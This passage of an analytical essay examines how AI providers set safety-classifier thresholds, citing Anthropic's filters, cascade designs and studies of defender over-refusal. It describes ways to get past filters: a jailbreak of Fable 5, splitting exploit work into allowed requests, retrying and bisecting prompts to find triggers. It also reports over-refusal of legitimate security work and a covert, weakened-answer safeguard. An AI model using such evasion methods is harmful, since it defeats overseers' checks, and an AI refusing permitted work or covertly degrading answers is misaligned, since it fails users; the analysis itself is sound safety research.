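| Public | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 5 | 1 | Block |
| Verified | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 | 1 | Allow |
| Verified, one account in 10,000 stolen | about 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 5 | 1 | Block |

The tipping point is an attacker share of about 1 in 50,000. A provider that checks identities carefully at enrolment but does little to protect accounts afterwards could easily exceed it. Looser filters also give attackers more reason to steal accounts.

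The example uses the same likelihood ratio for both groups. Elkan proved that a probability can be converted from one base rate to another this way if the two populations differ in nothing else. That assumption is doubtful for access tiers. Virologists routinely ask about viruses, so an alarming question about a virus is weaker evidence against a verified virologist than against a member of the public. If the ratio in the verified group were 5 instead of 50, the probability would be only 0.05% even with one account in 10,000 stolen, and the filter should allow the request. But it would also allow the same request from a thief, so the provider would need another way to detect the theft.

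### When the score is not a probability

The rule requires a probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. For example, a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples might give a request a score of 0.98. If the score is accurate for that mix, the request has a 98% chance of being harmful when half of all requests are. When only 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, Elkan's conversion lowers that chance to about 0.5%. A threshold of 0.98 can therefore be much stricter than it looks, because the filter may block requests that are very unlikely to be harmful.

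Scores can also be inaccurate on the same mix of cases the classifier was trained on. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) applied a fixed break-even rule to classifiers that could defer uncertain cases. In seven setups using prompted language models, the rule deferred all the traffic because the models' confidence scores were weak or uninformative. Thresholds chosen on separate calibration data reduced the modelled cost for all four trained classifiers. Elkan similarly advises finding the threshold by testing when a classifier ranks cases correctly but its confidence scores are exaggerated.

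This testing requires a lot of data when the probabilities are very low. To confirm that about 1 in 1,000 requests with a certain score is harmful, a provider needs some 10,000 labelled requests near that score to expect ten harmful ones. When Anthropic compared classifiers in its 2026 research, it avoided this problem by adjusting each one to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection. A fixed refusal rate is easy to measure and makes comparisons fair, but it doesn't show whether 0.1% is a better choice than 1%.

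### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably benign, a band it calls the *safety margin*. The classifiers are also meant to block ambiguous requests, such as finding vulnerabilities in software, which could serve defence or attack, and clearly harmful ones, such as building a chain of exploits.

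Part of the margin exists because missing a harmful request is worse than blocking a harmless one. A threshold of 0.1% already means blocking requests that are 99.9% likely to be harmless. Uncertainty about the score justifies a larger margin. Suppose a classifier estimates a 0.05% chance that a request is harmful, but the true figure is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower. The average of 0.5% and 0.005% is about 0.25%, so the filter should block the request even though its score is below the threshold. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same rule for weighing errors to security alerts, and likewise escalates highly uncertain alerts that fall slightly below the threshold.

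The margin also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks. An attacker who gets a request just past the classifier may obtain something the provider would have blocked only out of caution, while the classifier still blocks the dangerous material.

Anthropic made the margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people, so a miss could do more damage than on an older model. The company also wanted to release the model's other abilities widely without waiting for more precise classifiers. In biology, it blocked almost everything at launch. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. Avoiding that delay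 gave everyone outside biology earlier access. Biologists were sent to a weaker model, which is a smaller loss than getting no answer, so the fallback lowers $C_{FP}$ and justifies a stricter threshold.

Three days after the launch on June 9, 2026, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic suspended both models for all users. It then found in its own tests that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had reached only into the margin. Even so, it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

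Anthropic has an interest in describing the breach as minor. But if its description is right, the new classifier prevented very little harm, and harm prevention alone would not have justified it. The decision makes more sense if a miss could also lose Anthropic the government's confidence, and with it the ability to offer the model.

Developers can change what gets blocked by retraining the classifier as well as by moving the threshold. A classifier that better separates harmful from harmless requests needs a smaller margin. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained it. In the company's tests, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, though requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

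Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 also reports that the company chose a wider margin because of the model's greater ability in cybersecurity, apparently in comparison with Claude Opus 5, yet expected significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a 60% reduction in cybersecurity false positives and attributes part of it to a policy change that lets users have the model look for vulnerabilities but not develop exploits. The margin also varies by model. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that safety classifiers fired on 42% of one benchmark with Fable 5 but on only 5% with Opus 5, which is less capable in cybersecurity.

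### Two thresholds and a second check

A provider can set two thresholds, as Google's cascade does, and run a second check only on requests that score between them, rather than allowing or blocking every request based on one score. Kramár and colleagues note that the width of this band determines how much extra computation the second check requires.

The width should also depend on how good the second check is. Suppose again that a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 1,000, and that the delay and computation of a second check count as a loss of 0.01. If the second check never made a mistake, it would be worth running on any request with a probability of harm between 0.001% and 99%. If it missed one harmful request in five but still never blocked a harmless one, the upper limit would fall from 99% to about 0.5%. Above that, blocking the request immediately has a lower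 expected loss than running a second check that might wrongly clear an attack. When misses are much worse than false alarms, only a very reliable second check should be able to overrule the first.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested a design of this kind in November 2026 (*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*). They used Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text, to guard a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They ran 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 safe prompts, many of which contain alarming words. In the two-threshold version, Jev let through prompts scoring below 0.30 and blocked those scoring 0.90 or above. For prompts in between, Qwen wrote an answer and Jev checked it before release. The table includes their later comparisons with other thresholds.

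| Configuration | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused | Answers reviewed, share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% | none |
| One threshold, 0.50 | 2.4% | 10.8% | none |
| Two thresholds, 0.30 and 0.90 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| The same two thresholds, without the answer check | 6.5% | 1.6% | none |
| One threshold, 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% | none |
| Two thresholds, 0.60 and 0.80, with a stricter answer check | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

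The first two-threshold version refused far fewer safe prompts than the single threshold of 0.50 because it raised the score for an outright block to 0.90. The answer check offset some of this improvement. Jev checked 79 answers and blocked 13, including six answers to safe prompts. It allowed an answer to "What is suicide?", a question the single threshold had blocked, but blocked an answer about staging a massacre for a television show. Jev checked each answer without seeing the question, which is the weakness that exchange classifiers are meant to fix.

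A single threshold of 0.765 refused the same 4.0% of safe prompts as the two-threshold design and answered fewer harmful ones. Tuning all the thresholds of the two-threshold design together made it slightly better than the single threshold, but on the same prompts used for the tuning. Cognetti and Krishnamachari then chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts, with a 10% cap on refusals of safe ones, and tested them on the remaining 40%. Both designs answered 2.8% of harmful prompts and refused 14.0% of safe ones, well over the cap, and the best two-threshold setting had no middle band.

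This is one small test with one weak model, and not every answer to a harmful prompt was harmful. In a sample of 40 such answers from the unfiltered model, six were safe. Still, the test suggests tuning a single threshold properly before adding a second stage. Saving computation is a separate reason to use a cascade, as Anthropic and Google do.

The study also doesn't show which of the first two filters is better, because three-quarters of its prompts were harmful. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the rates in the table favour the stricter single threshold when more than about 1 in 470 prompts of this alarming kind is harmful, and the two-threshold version otherwise.

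### Costs that nobody can measure

No provider knows how much harm a missed request does, but the rule requires only the ratio of that harm to the harm of a false alarm, and a rough range may be enough. In the tier example, the filter should block the public request if a miss is worse than about 200 false alarms, and the verified request only if a miss is worse than about 20,000. Two people who put the ratio at 500 and 10,000 would both block the public request and allow the verified one, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 20.

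The rule also works in reverse, to find how many false alarms count as much as one miss at a given threshold. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) sets one of its thresholds to maximize the sum of two rates, the share of harmful requests caught and the share of harmless requests allowed. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, one percentage point of harmless requests contains about 100,000 times as many requests as one percentage point of harmful ones, so weighting the rates equally makes one miss count as much as about 100,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Applying those weights to error rates at the same base rate still makes one miss count as much as about 10,000 false alarms.

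Costs also have to be measured from the same baseline. Elkan found this rule broken in a well-known bank loan dataset, which assigned a cost to turning away a good customer but none to turning away a bad one. The bank's cash is the same in both cases, since it lends nothing. A filter designer would make a similar mistake by counting the lost value of a blocked answer as a cost and also counting the value of a delivered answer as a benefit.

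The harm from a filtering error can vary between requests, just as the loss from approving a fraudulent card payment depends on the size of the payment. A single threshold for everything from phishing emails to nerve agents would therefore be hard to defend.

### Attackers who adapt

Attackers learn what gets blocked and change what they send, whereas the calculations so far assume that their requests come from a fixed distribution. One reason Anthropic gives for its broad biology filter is that skilled actors can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. As the disguise improves, the likelihood ratio falls towards 1, and at 1 a flag does not change the probability that the sender is an attacker.

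An attacker can also divide a task among several requests. According to the Anthropic system card, Trajectory Labs, a company that tests safeguards, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, however, its testers split the task of building an exploit into defensive or educational requests that the policy allows, and in four of those sessions they obtained an exploit with help from a weaker model. A stricter threshold would have blocked some of these requests, but it would also have blocked many requests from defenders.

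An attacker can also keep trying. If a filter misses 5% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. The provider therefore needs to know how much effort a successful attack takes, as well as how many requests the filter misses.

Telling users about a filter also affects the threshold. Thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a statement in which Anthropic apologized for using safeguards that users could not see. Anthropic had chosen them because it could target them more narrowly, with very few false positives. Visible safeguards are easier to work around, and the company warned that keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a time. Honesty with users is probably worth the extra false positives, but they affect people who did nothing wrong.

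### Catastrophic harms

If a miss is a billion times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-billion chance of being harmful. No provider could collect enough labelled requests to check a classifier at that level, so in practice following the rule means blocking the whole subject. Anthropic came close to doing this with biology at Fable 5's launch.

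That conclusion can come from confusing the harm of a catastrophe with the harm of one dangerous answer that the filter misses. Suppose a catastrophe is as bad as a trillion false alarms. If one leaked answer raises its probability by one in a billion, the miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, and the thresholds in the tier example still hold. If it raises the probability by one in a million, the miss is as bad as a million false alarms, and the filter should block even the verified user. Nobody can reliably estimate that increase to within a factor of 1,000. The increase also depends on the kind of miss, because one answer leaves most of the work undone, while a universal jailbreak could supply the rest.

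A provider in this position can set a limit on misses directly instead of deciding how much weight to give each one. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) defines the missed-attack rate and the share of benign requests allowed as separate quantities, so a provider can cap the first and then maximize the second. *Beyond Red-Teaming* offers a stricter version, which sets the threshold at the lowest score that any known harmful example received, so the filter misses none of those examples. But this guarantees nothing about other attacks, and a single mislabelled example with a low score could make the filter block almost everything.

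Blocking can also do great harm. Anthropic considers biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good, so a filter that turns away drug researchers may delay treatments that would have saved lives. Both harms in the ratio are then large and unknown. A provider can more easily change the base rate, by checking who its users are and protecting their accounts.

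## Deciding where to be permissive

A permissive filter lets more borderline or harmful material through in exchange for fewer false positives. People who argue for permissive filters say strict ones harm legitimate users, drive customers to rivals, slow products down, obstruct defenders and doctors, and treat adults like children. They also point out that attackers can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider's filters. Some of these reasons are much better than others, and most hold only for certain subjects.

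### The biology filter on Fable 5

Anthropic's earlier biology filters blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons, but at Fable 5's launch in June 2026 the company sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it did this because it was worried that well-resourced groups would use its models for dangerous research, and because the models had become better at real scientific work.

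Its example concerns adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. Anthropic asked several models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. The model behind Fable 5 did better than specialized protein models, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. Someone designing a dangerous virus could use the same skill.

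Legitimate research can also look alarming. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxins in snake venom.

By Anthropic's early count, Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate was much higher in science, as it was with the company's 2025 classifiers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The filters apparently blocked close to 40% of the questions.

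The fallback reduces the harm to legitimate users, but it isn't always available. In Anthropic's tests on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer, Fable 5 scored zero on every task where a filter intervened.

On August 7, Anthropic introduced the retrained biology classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Experts inside and outside Anthropic had commented on the rewritten rules. The change mainly helped people with everyday questions, such as patients trying to understand a lab result, and gave clinicians more support. Researchers gained much less because the filter still covered dual-use topics such as virology. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

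The 85% reduction is an aggregate across Anthropic's products. A chat app where people ask about their symptoms would benefit far more than a drug company using the API, so the reduction on the API may be much smaller. In September, Anthropic also described the 85% more narrowly, as a reduction in how often the filters fire on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. A developer whose users ask harder questions would probably see a smaller reduction.

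Launching early with a strict, broad filter seems reasonable, because biologists would have gained nothing if Anthropic had delayed the launch until the better filter was ready. Users had the broad filter for only about 40 days, because Anthropic suspended the model from June 12 to July 1. It is less clear that the filter had to cover questions about blood tests, which don't help anyone build a weapon.

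### A more precise filter or a looser one

A fall in false positives can mean that a filter has become better, or only that it now blocks less. Suppose a filter flags 95 of 100 harmful requests and 5,000 of 100,000 harmless ones. The provider raises the threshold, and the filter now flags 80 of the harmful requests and 750 of the harmless ones. If the provider had retrained the classifier instead, it might have flagged 95 and 750. Users would notice the same 85% drop in false alarms either way, but the higher threshold lets through 20 harmful requests instead of 5. (These numbers are invented.)

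Readers need both error rates, from before and after a change, to tell whether a filter became more precise or just looser. For the biology filter, Anthropic published only the drop in fallbacks. It checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no miss rate. Retraining on more detailed rules probably did make the filter more precise. But Anthropic's diagram of the change also shows a thinner safety margin, so the filter probably became somewhat looser as well.

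The evidence on the cybersecurity filter is better. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports that the filter flagged every harmful example in the company's test. It also blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's filter did, though more than Opus 5's. These results suggest that the newer filter is more precise than Fable 5's. However, a language model decided which sessions were defensive, so blocking an attacker who posed convincingly as a defender would have counted as a false positive.

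The 60% improvement that Anthropic claims for this filter is harder to interpret, because part of it comes from the new policy of letting users look for vulnerabilities in source code, and a provider can reduce interventions by permitting more. Anthropic describes the figure once as 60% fewer false positives and once as about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, its programming tool.

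The new policy still blocks searching for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, because attackers often have only the compiled version, while defenders usually have the source. The distinction is sensible but works poorly for open-source software, whose code attackers can also read.

Anthropic's tests support allowing users to find flaws but not to write exploits for them. With the filters off, Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash in 78.7% of trials on a collection of open-source programs, about the same as Opus 5 at 79.4%. But it hijacked the program on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. In a test that used known flaws in the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences removed, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 98.0% of trials and Opus 5 in 52.4%. Letting Fable 5.1 find flaws therefore gives an attacker little that Opus 5 doesn't already offer, while blocking it from writing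 exploits withholds the new ability.

### Security work that looks like an attack

The best argument for permissive filters in cybersecurity is that defenders need the same information as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse to help defenders, using 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, yet the models refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive answers and answers too generic to act on as refusals.

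| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| System hardening (making a system more difficult to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| Containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |

Requests with attack vocabulary were thus 2.72 times as likely to be refused. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups of requests as semantically equivalent, but the percentages are consistent with the overall rate only if the comparison covers the whole dataset, with about 5% of requests in the first group. Students who used such words may also have asked about riskier tasks, so the words may not explain the whole difference.

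The study used models from 2024 and measured how often the models themselves refused requests, not how often filters blocked them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, 6.6%. These figures don't show how often the filter on a current model blocks defenders, but they are still relevant because a filter has the same difficulty inferring a request's purpose from its wording.

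The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said that they were authorized or that the task was part of a competition, against 11.6% of other requests. When the researchers removed these statements from refused requests, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%, although some requests might have succeeded on a second try anyway. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) argues that the system should establish authorization separately, not from text in the prompt. That seems right, since anyone can type that they are authorized. The percentages imply that only about 6% of the students' requests included such a statement. If attackers make such statements more often than that, a statement is evidence of an attack, and a well-calibrated filter would count it against the user.

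Security professionals made similar complaints about the filters themselves in 2026. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM's security group X-Force, said that Fable 5 "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post, according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that the filters had rerouted his routine work on incident response and forensics. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US saw far more blocks on legitimate security prompts than the 5% false-positive rate they attributed to Anthropic. Anthropic's 5% was actually the upper limit on the share of all sessions with any fallback, justified or not, so the rate among security professionals could be many times higher without contradicting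 it.

Complaints continued after the September update. In October, according to 72news.ru's *Нейросети отказались расследовать хакерские атаки из-за систем защиты* (2026), a Russian summary of an Axios report, hackers attacked the open coding platform OpenCode for two days straight. Leading models helped with the investigation at first, but safety systems blocked requests once the team tried to upload possibly malicious code. OpenCode had to get access to a less restricted OpenAI programme to continue. In November, a product engineer wrote in ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) that a safeguard stopped Claude Code's work after it found a security flaw in his own product that needed a one-line fix. Patching known flaws is one of the tasks the September update should have made easier.

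These people know the work and describe specific failures, but they give no counts, and users who got normal answers had little reason to write about it. Their accounts show that the filters obstruct real defensive work, but not how often.

Delay does the most harm during an attack. Writing for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty* that restrictive models hamper incident response while attackers work without such limits. Providers exempt some professionals after checking their identity, but the ./techtipsy author objects that approval takes several working days, which is little help to a company already under attack.

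Anthropic's line between finding and exploiting a flaw also hinders defenders. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, explains in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. An apparent vulnerability may be unreachable in practice, and testers also use exploits to check that a patch works. This is a strong objection to blocking exploits for everyone, but a much weaker one to blocking them for people the provider knows nothing about, because the same exploits would work against unpatched software.

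Filters should therefore be most permissive for tasks that help defenders more than attackers, such as securing a configuration, containing a break-in or fixing a known flaw. Medicine has similar tasks. A doctor interpreting a lab result needs no information that would help someone make a weapon, even if the conversation mentions a dangerous pathogen.

### Customers who leave

Strict filters can also drive customers away. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the filters. This is one person's account, and his company presumably benefits when customers use several models. Anthropic's September release also cut prices and offered business customers more privacy, so a rise in sales afterwards would be weak evidence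 of the filters' effect.

Losing customers over a strict filter costs the company money, but that doesn't make a dangerous answer any less dangerous. The loss matters to everyone else when those customers move to a service with weaker safeguards, because the strict filter no longer blocks their requests and the provider can no longer detect their misuse.

Commercial pressure can also push companies toward stricter filters. The government's intervention in June took Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks, which must have cost more than many complaints about false positives. In IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*, the engineer Jeff Crume suggests that AI companies now regard safeguards as necessary to stay in business. A common standard would reduce the pressure to loosen filters, since customers would have less to gain by switching. Anthropic has begun working with Amazon,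 Microsoft and Google on a standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is, but it does not set how strict a filter should be.

### Computing cost and delay

Saving computing power or time is a poor reason to make a filter permissive. A classifier has to score every exchange wherever the provider sets the threshold, so raising the threshold saves almost nothing. The exception is a cascade, where a looser first stage sends less traffic to the second. But that saving is now small, since Anthropic's 2026 design probably adds less than 1% to the compute.

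These drawbacks are a better reason to choose a fast classifier over one that reasons in writing. They may also justify leaving out a check on a product where little can go wrong. For instance, the homework app's developer could reasonably decide not to delay every answer by several seconds to check for mild swearing.

Making a filter more precise takes skilled people and time. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards, and the filter still blocked many harmless requests. A smaller provider may not have enough staff to do this, and would then have to accept more false positives or more false negatives. If its model has dangerous abilities, it should accept more false positives.

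### Adults' own choices

The ./techtipsy author compares a language model to a knife. People can use a knife to prepare food or injure someone, yet nobody has to show a government ID to buy one. More generally, an adult should not have to justify an ordinary request to a software company.

The argument for permissiveness is strongest when the main risk falls on the person asking. An adult who wants explicit fiction or advice on a risky mountain route is making a personal choice, and a provider that blocks the request substitutes its own judgement for theirs. Blocking can also make the person less safe, for example if someone who has already decided to take a drug can't find out which other drugs it interacts with.

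The argument is much weaker when the harm falls on other people, who haven't agreed to the risk. The knife comparison fits a one-line fix to the engineer's own product, but not a pathogen that could spread around the world. Even for personal choices, a filter cannot verify whether the user is an adult, or whether a question about overdoses comes from a nurse or someone in crisis. A provider can respond by leaving some settings to developers, who know more about their audience. It can also offer safety information instead of blocking the request, which respects the user's choice without ignoring the danger.

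### Open-weight models

Another objection is that filters hinder only honest people, because attackers can download an open-weight model, strip out its refusal training and run it themselves. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, argues in InternetUA's report that strict filters push law-abiding professionals towards Chinese open models such as the GLM family. The ./techtipsy author switched to GLM 5.3, hosted in the EU, and used it to confirm the flaw in his product, fix it and check the repair.

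Some people use open models to keep their work confidential, not to avoid filters. Paolo Stagno, technical director of Crowdfense, told InternetUA that his company looks for vulnerabilities on local systems so that the material never leaves its control. An unknown flaw can be worth millions of dollars. Loosening a cloud provider's filters would not bring that work back to the provider.

How much a filter achieves depends on what the closed model can do that the best open model can't. IBM describes GLM-5.2 as on par with Anthropic's Mythos on benchmarks, but doesn't name the benchmarks. In Anthropic's tests after the Amazon report, Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, matched Fable 5 on both the vulnerabilities and the demonstration exploit. Blocking those tasks on Fable 5 therefore didn't withhold anything an attacker couldn't get from Kimi K2.7.

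That result doesn't extend to harder tasks. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are about equally good at finding flaws but differ greatly in their ability to exploit them. An open model could likewise match the best closed models at finding flaws but be much worse at exploiting them. General benchmark scores are a poor guide to which filters are still useful, so a provider has to test the best open models on the specific tasks it blocks.

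A filter can be justified even if open models will eventually be able to do what it blocks. If it will be six months before open models can write a certain kind of exploit, the filter gives defenders that time to find and patch the flaws the exploit would use. The filter becomes less valuable as open models catch up, so the provider should repeat the comparison with them and stop blocking tasks they can do equally well.

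In biology, Anthropic judges that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities they "could not find anywhere else". If so, the existence of open models is not yet a reason to loosen the filter on weapons-related research. But explanations of blood tests were freely available long before Fable 5, so blocking them inconveniences patients without denying an attacker anything.

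## Responding when a filter fires

The provider's response to a flag largely determines how much a false positive hurts the user and also affects how much an attacker can learn about the filter.

After a refusal, a legitimate user has to rephrase the question or go elsewhere. An attacker learns that the filter flagged the prompt and can use this to work out why. If one sentence in a 16-sentence prompt triggers the filter, an attacker can find it in four tries by repeatedly testing half of the remaining text, and then reword it. The search is usually harder in practice because real classifiers classify the text as a whole, but every verdict still helps the attacker.

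Cutting off a streaming answer gives the attacker more information, because they also get the fragment and can see roughly where the answer triggered the filter. If the model is working as an agent, carrying out a long task on its own, the user can lose more than one answer. In Anthropic's Managed Agents service, a refused turn ends and the session goes idle, so a job left running overnight may stop after ten minutes.

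When a flagged request falls back to an older model, the user loses only what the newer model would have added. An attacker gets nothing they couldn't already get from the older model, but if the provider announces the switch, they learn that the request was flagged.

The provider can also answer the request and log it for later review. Users don't notice the filter, but an attacker still gets the answer. Logging alone suits misuse that takes many requests, such as an influence operation, because the provider can close the account before the operation achieves much. It is a poor choice if a single answer could do serious harm.

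Warning the account holder gives an honest developer time to find the customer causing trouble, but also gives an attacker time to move to another account. Suspending the account stops all the harmless work on it too, and one flag rarely justifies that because most flags for rare misuse are false. A human reviewer can check the context before the provider suspends anyone, but this takes too long for a live conversation and lets a stranger read text that may be confidential.

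### What happens on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic uses both fallbacks and outright blocks on Opus 5.5, depending on the subject.

| Flagged subject | Response | Charge if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity: writing exploits, scanning compiled programs for flaws, penetration testing | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | No |
| Biology: dual-use requests in virology, toxicology or molecular design | Falls back to Opus 5 | Yes |
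| Frontier AI development: for example, low-level code for certain AI chips | Falls back to Opus 5 | Yes |
| Distillation: attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Blocked outright | Yes |

A fallback only makes sense if the older model lacks the ability that worries the provider. Anthropic judges Opus 5 to be less capable than Fable 5 at long biology research projects, so Opus 5 can take the biology requests. Opus 5's own cybersecurity filter falls back to Opus 4.8, which is presumably why Opus 5.5 sends cybersecurity requests directly to Opus 4.8.

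Distillation means training one model on another's output. Anthropic does not explain why these requests have no fallback, but a competitor could presumably learn from an older model's reasoning too. Users can still ask Claude to explain why it did something.

In Anthropic's own apps, the conversation switches automatically to an older model when a filter fires, unless the user has turned this off. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer identifies the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on the older model until the user switches back, so one false positive can lower the quality of many later answers. Switching back may set off the filter again, because the flagged text is still in the conversation. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses, and the user can edit the message or send it to a less capable model.

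On the API, a developer gets only the refusal code unless they configure a fallback. In their guide to Fable 5, Bricken and colleagues warn that every request has to include the fallback because there is no account-wide setting. The code behind a retry button often builds its own request and can leave the fallback out. The homework app might handle a flagged question properly the first time, then fail when the student presses "try again".

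If the filter acts before the model has written anything, the developer's stream starts with the older model's answer. If it acts midway, the older model continues from the partial text. The developer can tell from the usage record which model answered, but the student won't know unless the app displays it. Anthropic's servers don't make the switch for every model. On Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic leaves the retry to the developer's own software.

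### Who pays for a blocked request

When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic did not charge for requests that its filters blocked before any output. On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, it now charges for such requests in biology, distillation and frontier AI development. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the filters, because attackers can test prompts for free when refusals are not billed. Anthropic chose these categories because they had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, so fewer innocent users should have to pay.

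Charging for refused prompts probably does little to deter people from probing the filter. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, so 10,000 test prompts of 1,000 tokens each would cost $100. A virologist whose long document is refused also has to pay. Anthropic may not count that refusal as a false positive, since it designed the filter to catch dual-use virology.

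If a filter stops an answer midway, Anthropic charges for the input and the text already streamed, then charges separately for the fallback answer at the older model's rates. Providers store a processed version of a long conversation (a cache) so that later turns cost less, but each model needs its own cache, so switching models normally means paying to store the conversation again. According to Bricken and colleagues, storing 100,000 tokens for a new model costs as much as 125,000 or 200,000 ordinary input tokens, while reading them from an existing cache costs as much as 10,000. After a fallback, Anthropic charges the lower cache-reading price.

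Developers who handle the retry themselves have to claim this credit, and on Anthropic's API they have five minutes to do so. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* requires a special flag on both the original request and the retry, so a developer who adds it only after a refusal can't claim the credit.

### The hidden safeguards on Fable 5

The fallback for AI development was initially hidden from users. Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's 319-page system card that the model would still answer requests "targeting frontier LLM development", but less effectively, and that this would be "not visible to the user". Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, and the company argued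 that a technical measure would avoid helping those most willing to break the terms.

AI researchers objected within hours of the launch on June 9. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Others worried that academics could no longer benchmark the model reliably, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the case that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's. Ball's and Howard's objections would also apply, at least partly, to a visible restriction.

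The next day, Anthropic reversed its decision to hide the safeguards. Users would now see when a flagged request fell back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust, which takes time". Anthropic had wanted to release the model quickly, but now called hiding the safeguards "the wrong tradeoff".

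Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, quotes a spokesperson who said the company did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimize their chips. Willison would have preferred the company to drop this category of refusals entirely.

### Whether to tell users

Anthropic's reason for secrecy has some merit, because an attacker who can't tell that the filter has acted can't search for the sentence that triggered it. But secrecy works less well when the attacker can check the answer. A developer who asks for faster chip code can run the result and measure its speed, or compare it with another model's attempt. Anthropic had also disclosed that the safeguard existed, so competitors knew to look for it.

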